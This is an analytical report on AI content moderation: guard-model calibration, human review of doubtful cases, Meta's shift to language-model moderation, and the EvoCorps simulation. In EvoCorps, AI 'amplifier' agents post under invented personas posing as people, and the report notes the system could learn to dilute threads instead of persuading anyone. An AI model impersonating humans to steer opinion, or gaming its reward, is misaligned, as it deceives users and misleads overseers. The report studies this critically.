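Newer guard models still differ a lot. In *Exstill* (2026), a developer compared its own guards with four public ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. But Llama Guard 4 was much worse at detecting harm, and its English F1 score was 13 to 15 points below that of the developer's larger guard. The developer has an interest in the result, but the pattern matches Hu's.

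An earlier audit, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found that guard models were overconfident. It tested nine of them on twelve sets of chatbot requests and replies. Even the best-calibrated models had average errors of 0.14 on requests and 0.11 on replies. Single words could also change the probabilities a lot. The original Llama Guard gave a blank space a 76% chance of being safe, but the word "unsafe" on its own only 18%.

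Liu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, with much less success than Hu. They chose the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. The original Llama Guard's average error on requests fell only from 0.285 to 0.263, and the error of another guard model, MD-Judge, rose from 0.114 to 0.145 on replies. Hu, by contrast, chose and tested each temperature on the same mixture of items. Improvements as large as Hu's therefore probably require labelled examples from the site where the scores will be used.

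### When harmful comments are rare

Even a perfectly calibrated score stops being calibrated when the base rate changes. Half of Hu's items are harmful, while on an ordinary site the share might be 2%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines this kind of change as a prevalence shift, in which harmful items become rarer or more common but otherwise look the same as before. If that is all that changes, there is an exact correction:

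new odds = old odds × (odds of harm on the site ÷ odds of harm in the test set).

Suppose a model's scores were calibrated on a test set in which half the comments were harmful. A score of 0.8 then means an 80% chance of harm, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where only 2% of comments are harmful, those odds must be multiplied by 2/98, which gives 0.082, or a 7.5% chance of harm. By the same calculation, a score of 0.99 means a 67% chance. Harmless verdicts become more reliable, since a score of 0.2 means a 0.5% chance of harm instead of 20%.

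Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it lowers high scores and raises low ones, while a lower base rate requires lowering all of them. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration error on medical images grew as the base rate moved away from that of the development data, and that temperature scaling alone wasn't enough to fix it.

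A site's comments will also differ from the benchmark data. One of Hu's benchmarks, XSTest, consists partly of harmless requests designed to look dangerous, so the models might flag far fewer ordinary comments. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that a classifier calibrated on one distribution of data is unlikely to stay calibrated on another. To find out whether the scores are still calibrated on its own comments, a site has to label a random sample of them.

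The base rate also affects which model is best. Hu compares them with this formula:

cost per comment = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + base rate × λ × miss rate.

Here λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. The table gives the weighted number of errors per 100 comments, counting each false positive as 1 and each miss as λ. It also includes GPT-4.1-mini, which Hu left out of this comparison, and the option of flagging nothing.

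| | 5% harmful, λ = 1 | 50% harmful, λ = 1 | 5% harmful, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.0 | 32.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.1 | 13.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.7 | 15.3 | 17.9 |
| Flag nothing | 5.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When half of the comments are harmful, Qwen2.5-32B's expected loss from errors is less than half of OLMo's. At a base rate of 5%, OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the six general models because it rarely flags harmless comments, even though it misses more than half of the harmful ones. Flagging nothing gives a lower loss still. At that base rate, a miss would have to be nearly four times as bad as a false positive before any of the six became worth using, though about 1.4 times is enough for GPT-4.1-mini. Many sites would say that a missed threat is more than four times as bad as a needless flag, but they have to make that judgement before they can choose a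 model.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A site can also accept the model's decision only when its confidence is high and have people check the rest. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021), an early study by Jigsaw and Google, found that moderators' time was better spent on the comments where the model's uncertainty was highest than on those with the highest toxicity scores.

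Hu ranked the items by token probability and measured the error rate on those left to the model.

| Model | No review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

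Reviewing a random half of the items would catch about half the errors. If the reviewers are always right, reviewing the half that the model is least confident about catches 84% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors but only 62% of OLMo's, even though OLMo has one of the lowest calibration errors in the test.

Calibration is separate from whether a model gives its mistakes lower confidence than its correct decisions. A model that gives every decision 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which comments to review. A model that gives 99% to all of its correct decisions and 98% to all of its mistakes is badly overconfident about the mistakes, yet reviewing its least confident decisions would catch every one of them. Temperature scaling keeps the decisions in the same order of confidence, so it wouldn't change any number in the table above.

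The best measure of confidence therefore depends on what it is used for. Stated confidence was better calibrated in Hu's test, but token probability ranked errors better for all six models. One likely reason is that a scale of 1 to 10 produces many ties. A third measure, how often the model gave the same answer when asked five times, ranked errors worse than token probability for every model.

The same confidence threshold can also give very different accuracy on different tasks. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a decision and a confidence level instead of writing text. With a threshold of 0.8, Jev could decide 72% of the Bluesky posts by itself, and it was right on 94% of those. At the same threshold, it was only 68% accurate at picking which rule, if any, a Reddit comment had broken.

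Laya's results show how a seemingly good calibration figure can mislead. On a test of Facebook's hate speech rules, Mazzoni and Failla measured the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Laya scored 0.214, slightly better than Jev's 0.223. But Laya was right only 22% of the time, so its confidence was less accurate than a constant 22% on every item, which would have scored 0.17. Jev was right 51% of the time, and a constant 51% would have scored 0.25, so its confidence was informative. Laya was right on only 28% of the few answers it gave with a confidence of at least 0.8.

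### Learning when to escalate

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's verdict is wrong. The language model answers each moderation question with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the policy doesn't settle the case. The second model combines the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and any answer of 2 or 3 into an estimated probability that the verdict is right. If that probability falls below a threshold, a person reviews the case.

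The separate codes for uncertainty are useful because each kind of uncertainty needs a different response. A senior moderator might resolve a case with unclear evidence, but if the policy has a gap, someone has to rewrite it.

On a set of English texts, the second model escalated 148 of GPT-4o mini's roughly 900 answers, compared with 331 for the best single measure of uncertainty. The reported F1 scores imply that the second model caught about 105 of the 150 errors and the single measure about 117, so the second model caught almost as many with less than half the reviewing. On short videos, the second model ranked errors better than the single measures for GPT-4o mini but worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Asking the language models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and made calibration worse.

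Bachar and colleagues report that their method cut the cost for GPT-4o mini by 71% compared with the best single measure, from $132 to $38. This saving looks far too high, because their formula counts each caught error twice: it charges nothing for the error and also subtracts what the error would have cost. They put the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an uncaught error. On that basis, the total without double counting is 140 for their method, 245 for the single measure and 150 for no review at all. Their method is still clearly better than the single measure, but it saves only about 7% compared with no review.

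Reviews are simply expensive in this example. If the probabilities are calibrated, a review is worth its cost only when

chance that the verdict is wrong > cost of a review ÷ cost of an uncaught error.

With a ratio of 0.64, people should check only verdicts that are more likely wrong than right. If an uncaught error cost 20 times as much as a review, they should check every verdict with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An overconfident model would assign 99% confidence to many of those verdicts, so the site would never send them for review.

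## What do platforms report about mistakes in use?

The error rates so far come from tests in which researchers had a label for every comment. Platforms have no such labels for the billions of posts they handle, so their mistakes are much harder to count. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is an important case because it handed much of its moderation to language models in 2026.

### Meta's switch to language models

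In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to find and remove content that breaks its rules, and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to deploy them only once they consistently did better than its existing methods.

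The early test results were impressive, but they mostly concerned fraud, and none involved insults, hate speech or extremism in comments. The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Meta added that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier tools covered about 80 languages, but a model that can process a language may still judge it inaccurately.

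By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta reportedly wanted to pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* (The Decoder) summarises a Financial Times report in which an insider complained that the models still removed or quietly hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

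In November, unnamed employees told the Guardian that Meta's moderation systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

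Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since the switch saves Meta money and puts moderators out of work. The employees probably also hear mostly about cases that went wrong, so their accounts can't show how common mistakes are, and Meta's figures can't either.

### How to read "13% fewer mistakes"

Meta's statement that AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than humans doesn't give the error rate for either. The AI's error rate would be 0.87% if humans get 1% of decisions wrong, but 34.8% if they get 40% wrong.

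It is also unclear whether Meta's phrase, mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content", refers to the number of harmless posts removed or the share of removals that were wrong. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. A system that finds 10% more violations would correctly remove 990 posts instead of 900. Wrong removals would drop to 87 if their number fell by 13%, but only to about 94 if their share fell by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, because the system removes more posts overall.

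The number of decisions matters even more. A million decisions with an error rate of 5% produce 50,000 mistakes. Two million decisions with an error rate 13% lower, or 4.35%, produce 87,000. At that lower rate, total mistakes rise once the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%, since 1 ÷ 0.87 is about 1.15. Meta wants its systems to catch things that no team caught before, so growth on that scale is quite possible. The extra decisions may well be worth making, but more people would have harmless posts removed.

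Average accuracy can also improve while accuracy on the hardest cases gets worse. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 decisions, 1,000 involve sarcasm, slang or a language with little training data.

| | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 routine cases | 450 (5%) | 315 (3.5%) |
| 1,000 difficult cases | 200 (20%) | 250 (25%) |
| All cases | 650 | 565 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 25% more on difficult cases, so Meta and its employees could both be right. Meta's own results suggest the improvement is uneven. If mistakes fell by more than 60% for sexual solicitation but only 13% on average, some other categories must have improved by less than 13% or got worse, assuming the tests measured the same thing. Uneven results would also fit the language and dialect errors that researchers have found in controlled studies.

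Meta's comparison also depends on who decided what was a mistake. The ordinary reviewers can't have decided this alone, because Meta was comparing the AI with them. Perhaps specialists checked both. The Decoder reports that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions, so if reviewers routinely misread a dialect, the models probably will too. If the specialists also misread it, the test will count both the reviewers and the models as correct.

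The figures may not be new, either. Meta had already given the same 13% and 10% in June, around the time it told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The "latest tests" cited in November either gave the same two results five months later or were old tests. Meta could resolve most of these questions by publishing the number of decisions and mistakes for each language and type of content, along with how it checked them.

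### A leaked figure from 2020

Critics of automated moderation often cite a much worse number. Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorism wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to leaked documents mentioned in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026), an article for the digital rights group EFF.

The Wired article *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* traces the number to a December 2020 internal review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked the review with many other files. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* says Politico and 16 other American outlets arranged to begin publishing stories about the files in October 2021. The figure is six years old and is not direct evidence about today's language models.

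From the start, a Facebook spokesperson called it wrong and said the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance. But *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, quotes an admission from an internal document: "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic."

York and McSherry's wording could suggest that Facebook deleted 77% of all peaceful Arabic posts, which is hard to believe. Wired wrote that the algorithms "wrongly flag posts 77 percent of the time", which more plausibly means that 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, a precision of 23%. The system in the worked example of 10,000 comments had a precision of 27%, even though it flagged only 5% of harmless comments.

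Terrorist content is probably much rarer than the toxic comments in that example, so the false positive rate could have been far lower. If one post in 10,000 was terrorist and the algorithms caught 90% of those, a precision of 23% would mean they flagged about three harmless posts in every 10,000. On the same assumption, 99.99% of posts flagged by coin flip would be harmless, compared with 77% of those the algorithms flagged, although Wired calls the result "worse than a coin flip".

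Wrongful removals tend to fall on particular subjects. During the Gaza war of May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa after confusing the mosque in Jerusalem with a terrorist group. A system can have a tiny false positive rate across all Arabic posts and still block nearly all posts about one mosque.

According to the University of Edinburgh's *deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025), outside researchers examined almost 450 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, all about the 2021 violence in the Middle East, and judged that more than half should have stayed up. The share could be quite different for other subjects.

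### What appeals can show

According to the leaked review, nearly half of the advertisers who appealed against the loss of their accounts had lost them by mistake. The share of mistakes among all disabled accounts may be lower, because advertisers who broke no rules have more reason to appeal.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation and how many decisions they reverse. These numbers are easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments, 200 of them wrongly. If 30% of the people whose comments were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 60 justified appeals and 40 unjustified ones. Reviewers who judge every appeal correctly will restore 60 comments, which is 60% of the appeals and 6% of the removals, although 20% of the removals were wrong.

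The platform can now report that it reversed 60% of appealed decisions, or that it reversed 6% of all removals. The true share of wrong removals is 20%. If the reversals are correct, the 6% is a minimum for that share. The 60% is a poor estimate of it because it depends heavily on who appeals.

Both numbers can also fall without any improvement in moderation. If the platform hides the appeal button and half as many people in each group use it, reversals drop from 6% to 3% of removals. If a model reviews its own decisions and repeats 80% of its mistakes, it would restore only 12 of the 60 harmless comments, and the reversal rate would fall from 60% to 12%.

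*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. In March, Meta had written that people would continue to play a "key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. Both statements can be true if people review only the appeals that the software passes on to them.

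Some mistakes never reach an appeal. People can't appeal if they don't know that a platform has hidden their post, and someone who uploads a video from a war zone may be unable to appeal to Facebook. EFF cites a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much evidence of serious crimes is disappearing this way. Platforms also can't use authors' appeals to find abusive posts they missed, because authors don't appeal when their posts stay up. Other users report some of these posts, but Harrison Dupré writes that Meta has left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them.

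A platform can avoid most of these problems by having people who know the language and local politics check a random sample of its decisions. A sample of removed posts would show how many removals were wrong, and a sample of posts left up would show how much the system missed. Harmful posts are rare, so the second sample would have to be much larger.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

Independent checking is one of the subjects of an inquiry that began on 1 October 2026 with the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board is a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently. It asked for public comments on six subjects:

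- how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers
- when a system should pass a case to a person
- how to use context without introducing bias or invented facts
- how well models handle images, video, audio and languages with little training data
- how to explain decisions and handle appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

The resulting report is meant to guide the whole industry. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may see the error rates missing from Meta's public statements. But outsiders will be able to check the conclusions only if Meta lets the Board publish enough of the evidence.

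The Board's leaders had already cautiously welcomed the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues hoped for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in neglected languages. They also worried that language models would effectively determine what people may say, and urged Meta to publish its test results across different cultures and conflict zones.

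Speed is the most obvious argument for automation, because human reviewers alone can't keep up with the volume. Software can also combine clues that look harmless on their own. Meta describes an account takeover that its AI detected from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile.

Moderators' welfare is also a strong argument for automation. EFF acknowledges that moderators often look at horrific material for little pay, with devastating effects on their mental health. But automation shifts some of this work to the people who label training data, who see similar material.

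Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. Meta argues that AI helps it apply human judgement more evenly, and thousands of contractors do judge similar posts differently. But Xie and Alanwar's models changed at least 13% of their decisions when the same comments arrived in different batches. Even a perfectly consistent model would make the same mistake about every similar post, whereas with many human reviewers, a harmless joke might reach someone who understands it. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* raises the concern about repeated mistakes for the whole internet, where a handful of models could end up shaping moderation.

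Most of the critics don't want to abolish automation. ECNL favours models that support human decisions instead of replacing them. York and McSherry would let software flag and prioritise posts while people interpret context and decide every appeal. They also want regular audits for bias, and they oppose laws that force platforms to automate. The main difficulty is cost, since their proposal requires many of the reviewers that Meta is replacing. Meta's job cuts in May 2026 included platform safety staff. In *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, APC expects the harm from losing them to fall mostly on the Global South, where earlier moderation failures contributed to persecution offline.

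CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that fights online antisemitism and partners with Meta, worries more about what the models will miss. In its submission to the inquiry, it accepts that language models could review more content and free people for difficult cases, but it gives examples of coded hatred, such as a juice box emoji that stands for Jews. A threshold strict enough to catch such comments would also flag comments about actual juice.

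CyberWell also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. Such accounts are few, so this inconsistency would barely affect an error rate that counts every post equally, even though one of their posts can reach more people than thousands of ordinary comments.

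## How does a like-weighted analyst judge a thread?

EvoCorps, the research system that posts calming replies in a simulated social network, gives popular comments more weight, so a comment that nobody noticed doesn't count as much as one that thousands of people liked. Its analyst, the language model that judges whole discussions, has to consider likes in everything it assesses, including a discussion's main viewpoint, extremism and sentiment.

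When the analyst raises an alert, a "strategist" model plans a response, a "leader" writes the main reply, and "amplifiers" post supporting comments under invented personas. The system uses at least 8 agents for a discussion at extremism level 2 and at least 30 at level 4. The simulated amplifiers pose as people, but Lin and colleagues oppose deceptive use and write that real versions should identify themselves as AI and never impersonate people.

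The idea behind the weighting is sensible. An inflammatory comment with no likes probably influences few people, while one with hundreds can set the tone for later readers. Likes can also show where an attack is happening, because malicious accounts in the simulation upvote two of their own comments each round to make them more visible.

### Twenty comments, two averages

The prompt contains this rule for how much each comment counts towards the extremism level:

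weight of a comment = (its likes + 1) ÷ (sum of likes + 1 over all comments).

Adding 1 gives comments without likes a small weight instead of none. (The prompt doesn't define the denominator, "total weighted likes", but this reading makes the weights add up to 1.) The level of the discussion is then the sum of each comment's weight times its level.

Take an invented thread of 20 comments. One is inflammatory and very popular, ten are harmless, and nine are mild complaints.

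| Comments | Level | Likes each | Likes + 1, all together | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 120 | 121 | 64% |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 50 | 26% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 10% |

The plain average is (3 + 0 + 9) ÷ 20, or 0.6. The weighted average is (121 × 3 + 50 × 0 + 18 × 1) ÷ 189, which is 381 ÷ 189, or 2.02. EvoCorps intervenes at level 2, so the weighted average sets off an alert and the plain average doesn't come close. (It is a narrow result, since two more likes for the harmless comments would bring the weighted average below 2.)

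The plain average describes what people wrote, which was mostly harmless. The weighted average is closer to what people approved of, and 120 of the 169 likes went to one inflammatory comment. The weighted average of 2.02 is close to level 2, "strong criticism", but no comment in this thread was at that level, since one was worse and the other 19 were milder.

The formula also leaves out the original post, although the model has to give the post a separate level. An inflammatory post with polite comments could therefore score close to 0, unless the model departs from the formula and counts the post.

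Weighting by likes can also hide a threat. If the popular comment is replaced with the arsonist's call for petrol and matches, at level 4 and with no likes yet, the weighted average falls to 22 ÷ 69, or 0.32. The plain average is only 0.65, so any kind of averaging would miss this comment, but weighting halves a score that is already too low. The prompt includes the principle that extreme comments with few likes should have minimal impact. A real site would need a separate check for single dangerous comments.

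### Problems in the prompt

The formula is one line in a long prompt, and other parts of the prompt conflict with it. According to another line, a single extreme comment with 50 or more likes can raise the level from 1 to 3. Under the formula, this happens only in a thread with few other comments and likes. Suppose one comment at level 4 has 50 likes and all the others are at level 1. The average reaches 3 only if the others have a combined weight of 25 or less, which is about 12 comments with one like each. If the inflammatory comment in the 20-comment thread had 50 likes instead of 120, the average would be 1.44. A model following the formula would not raise that thread's level, but it might put the thread at 3 if it followed the line about 50 likes instead.

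The sample answer in the prompt doesn't follow the formula either. It lists two comments:

| Sample comment | Contribution in the sample | Contribution by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, no likes | 0.1 | 1/52 × 1 = 0.02 |
| Level 3, 50 likes | 2.5 | 51/52 × 3 = 2.94 |

Comments left out of the sample couldn't explain the difference. The formula gives the second comment 51 times the weight of the first, while the sample numbers imply a ratio of about 8. The sample also lists an overall extremism level of 0, which can't be right for these two comments and is presumably a placeholder.

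A model might copy such numbers or drift towards them. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average when the note was included. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. In a follow-up with one model and one task, a warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the effect.

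In that study, the earlier score looked like a real verdict on the same text. The numbers in the EvoCorps prompt are visibly part of a template, so they may have less influence. Still, leaving them out would be easy, and Lin and colleagues did so for the strategist. Its sample answer has blank fields and its instructions forbid copying example numbers, but the analyst's prompt has neither safeguard.

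The order of the answer is probably a more serious problem. The sample answer gives the overall extremism level before the levels of the individual comments and the "final calculation". Unless the model reasons before it answers, it has to choose the overall level before calculating it, and the calculation may then justify a guess. Moving the overall level to the end would fix this.

The wording could also bias the grades. Each thread comes with a request to analyse the content "and malicious comments", although most comments in the simulation come from ordinary users. A model that takes this literally will look for malice in every comment.

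### Should a language model do the arithmetic?

For the 20-comment thread, the analyst has to choose 20 levels, calculate 20 weights, multiply each weight by its level and add up the results, all in text. A strong current model that works through the sum before answering should manage that. Longer threads are riskier. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long texts made up of many short items, with questions such as which label was the most common. Most models scored below 50% when the text was 128,000 tokens long. Giving four models the correct label for every item raised their scores by only about 1 to 11 points, so the main difficulty was finding and combining the information, not labelling it.

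Those texts were roughly a hundred times as long as a thread of 20 short comments, so the result matters mainly for viral posts. But the arithmetic doesn't need a language model. As Bertsch and colleagues note about their simpler tasks, a program could have a model label each item separately and then do the counting itself. For EvoCorps, the model would return a level for each comment, and a few lines of ordinary code would apply the weights without arithmetic errors.

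This would also make it possible to hide the likes while the model chooses the levels. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites research in which signs of other people's approval swayed even reasoning models, a bandwagon effect. If that happens here, likes affect the result twice, through a comment's weight and through its level. It is hard to predict whether they would raise or lower the level. Popularity might make an extreme comment seem normal, or the prompt's warnings about popular extreme comments might push its level up. In the 20-comment thread, moving the inflammatory comment down one level would lower the average from 2.02 to 1.38, and moving it up one level would raise it to 2.66.

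Hiding the likes wouldn't stop neighbouring comments from affecting the levels, which happened with Xie and Alanwar's models. To prevent this, the model would have to score each comment alone.

### What sets off an alert

The sample answer lists three triggers:

- an extremism level of at least 2
- a sentiment score below 0.35
- highly liked negative content

One trigger seems to be enough, because under the prompt's instructions popular extreme or negative content should lead to an intervention even if the other measures are moderate.

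The extremism trigger depends on rounding, because the levels are whole numbers and a weighted average rarely is. If the model rounds to the nearest level, an average of 1.5 becomes a 2, and the inflammatory comment in the 20-comment thread would need only 55 likes to set off an alert. It would need 117 if the model didn't round or always rounded down.

The sentiment trigger is even less clear. Neither of the analyst's prompts defines the sentiment scale, and the sample answer has no field for the score, so perhaps another part of the program calculates it. The evaluation of EvoCorps scores "very negative" as 0, "negative" as 0.25 and "neutral" as 0.5. If the analyst's scale is similar, a thread of equally popular comments, 60% of them negative and 40% neutral, would score exactly 0.35, and one more negative comment would set off an alert. Many discussions of floods, layoffs or a lost cup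 final must be at least that negative.

The trigger for highly liked negative content doesn't specify a number. Taken literally, it covers the mourner's comment about losing a brother if a few hundred people liked the comment to show sympathy. A sensible model wouldn't classify the comment as an attack, but only by using its own judgement instead of the rule. The trigger could also apply to any popular complaint about a government or company.

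The averaging creates another problem when the analyst judges the discussion again after a response to see whether it has improved. Suppose the alert about the 20-comment thread leads to eight calm replies at level 0, with no likes. If the analyst counts these replies, the average falls to 381 ÷ 197, or 1.93, below the threshold. The alert would end even though nobody had changed their mind and the inflammatory comment still had its 120 likes.

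This affects more than one thread because EvoCorps learns from the analyst's measurements. Its reward for each round is the rise in sentiment minus the rise in extremity, weighted equally. The system records actions that earned a high enough reward and uses that record in later plans. It could therefore learn to choose responses that dilute a discussion over responses that persuade anyone. The published results avoid this problem because they count only comments by ordinary users.

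### The experiment

Lin and colleagues simulated 50 ordinary users for 30 time steps. Two small language models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, played the users, who read a stream of news and could post, comment, like and share. For some news items, a language model had written a more extreme version, and a factual correction followed four steps later. When negative news appeared, 15 malicious accounts responded with short, angry comments.

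The experiment compared four conditions. One had neither attackers nor any intervention. The other three had attackers and either no defence, a fact-checking model or EvoCorps. The fact-checking model assessed each post three steps after publication and removed those it classified as false with more than 90% confidence. Its input included the number of likes, but only as background, since popularity doesn't make a claim true or false.

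These are the final averages, on scales from 0 to 100. A higher sentiment score is more positive, and lower toxicity and extremity scores are better.

| Condition | Sentiment | Toxicity | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 33.4 | 8.2 | 44.7 |
| Attack, no defence | 25.1 | 9.7 | 45.1 |
| Attack, fact-checking | 29.0 | 8.7 | 41.8 |
| Attack, EvoCorps | 39.2 | 7.9 | 31.1 |

EvoCorps did best on all three measures. It beat fact-checking by a wide margin on sentiment and extremity, but by only 0.8 points on toxicity. That is less than the standard deviation of 1.0 in the fact-checking condition, and fact-checking was slightly ahead on toxicity at step 10.

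The attack raised final extremity by only 0.4 points, while EvoCorps lowered it by 14 points, so nearly all of that reduction went beyond undoing the attack. EvoCorps mostly made ordinary users express milder opinions than they would have if left alone. Whether that is an improvement depends on what they were arguing about.

The ordinary users were also easy to influence, because Lin and colleagues gave them profiles that made them responsive to friends' reactions and to what the group seemed to think. One sample profile describes a delivery driver with a "thoughtful but impressionable" tone. Real people might resist a crowd of coordinated replies, especially if they knew the replies came from software. Lin and colleagues acknowledge they didn't model this reaction.

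Simulations of this kind can suggest useful things to test on real people. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as a way to generate hypotheses, not a closed predictive model. In its simulations, targeting the accounts that spread the most hate speech reduced the spread by 7.5% to 12.9% in densely connected networks, but increased it in a sparse one.

### Would the analyst intervene without an attack?

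In the condition without attackers, sentiment fell from 57.0 at the first step to 33.4 at the last. The final score is 0.334 on a scale from 0 to 1, just below the analyst's trigger of 0.35. If the analyst measured sentiment the same way, the average discussion among ordinary users would have set off an alert.

The evaluation doesn't quite match how the analyst judges a thread, because it counted every comment equally, while the analyst weights sentiment by likes. Weighting would have raised the score if people liked the more cheerful comments, and lowered it if they liked the angry ones.

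But the published average probably understates how negative the discussions had become by the end, because each figure covers all comments up to that step, including the more positive early ones. The average was 36.2 at step 20 and 33.4 at step 30. If people wrote the same number of comments in every step, sentiment over the last ten steps averaged about 28, well below the trigger.

It isn't unusual for a simulated network to turn negative without attackers. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) found that theirs developed echo chambers and that the most polarised voices gained extra attention. They suggest that this may happen because emotional reactions and network growth reinforce each other. In EvoCorps, some of the negativity may simply come from the prompt, which describes ordinary users as passionate, emotionally expressive and opinionated.

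None of the four conditions runs EvoCorps on a peaceful network, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the analyst would raise a false alarm. That is a serious gap, because most real discussions aren't under attack. A fifth condition, with EvoCorps and no attackers, would have filled it.

### What happened without the analyst

To find out how much each role contributes, Lin and colleagues removed one at a time and ran the attack again.

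| Role removed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 7.9 | 31.1 |
| Analyst | 33.9 | 8.5 | 33.5 |
| Strategist | 30.9 | 8.6 | 41.0 |
| Leader | 28.4 | 8.4 | 41.9 |
| Amplifiers | 26.9 | 9.5 | 43.2 |

Removing the analyst did the least damage on sentiment, extremity and three measures of how well people argued. The only exception was toxicity, where removing the leader did slightly less. Without the analyst, EvoCorps kept 83% of its reduction in extremity and 62% of its improvement in sentiment, both measured against the undefended network.

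Lin and colleagues emphasise that the results became less stable without the analyst, with the standard deviation of sentiment rising from 2.0 to 5.3. They take this as a sign that the analyst helps the system respond at the right moments. They may be right, but removing the amplifiers also raised the standard deviation, to 4.9, so the analyst isn't the only role that stabilises the results.

In the test that removed the analyst, a simple program took its place. The program searched the post and its immediate comments for very negative or extreme expressions and alerted the strategist when their score passed a threshold. The test therefore compares a language model with a keyword search, which did surprisingly well.

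The attackers may have made keyword detection easy, because their instructions called for swear words, capital letters and open rage. A keyword search would probably fail against someone like the polite neighbour, and the analyst might be much more valuable there.

The comparison can't show whether weighting by likes helps. Unlike the keyword program, the analyst is a language model that follows trends over time and considers feedback and other threads. Any of these differences could explain why the full system did better. The appendices don't include a separate test of the weighting either.

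Such a test would be simple to run. The same analyst could judge each discussion twice, once with weights based on likes and once with equal weights, with nothing else changed. The two versions would disagree about threads like the one with 20 comments. People who didn't know what either version had decided could then read those threads and say which ones needed a response.

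## When do a few popular comments decide the verdict?

In the invented thread of 20 comments, the EvoCorps rule gives 64% of the weight to one inflammatory comment with 120 likes, and that comment alone pushes the thread over the alert threshold. Whether this is a flaw or the purpose of weighting depends on what likes measure.

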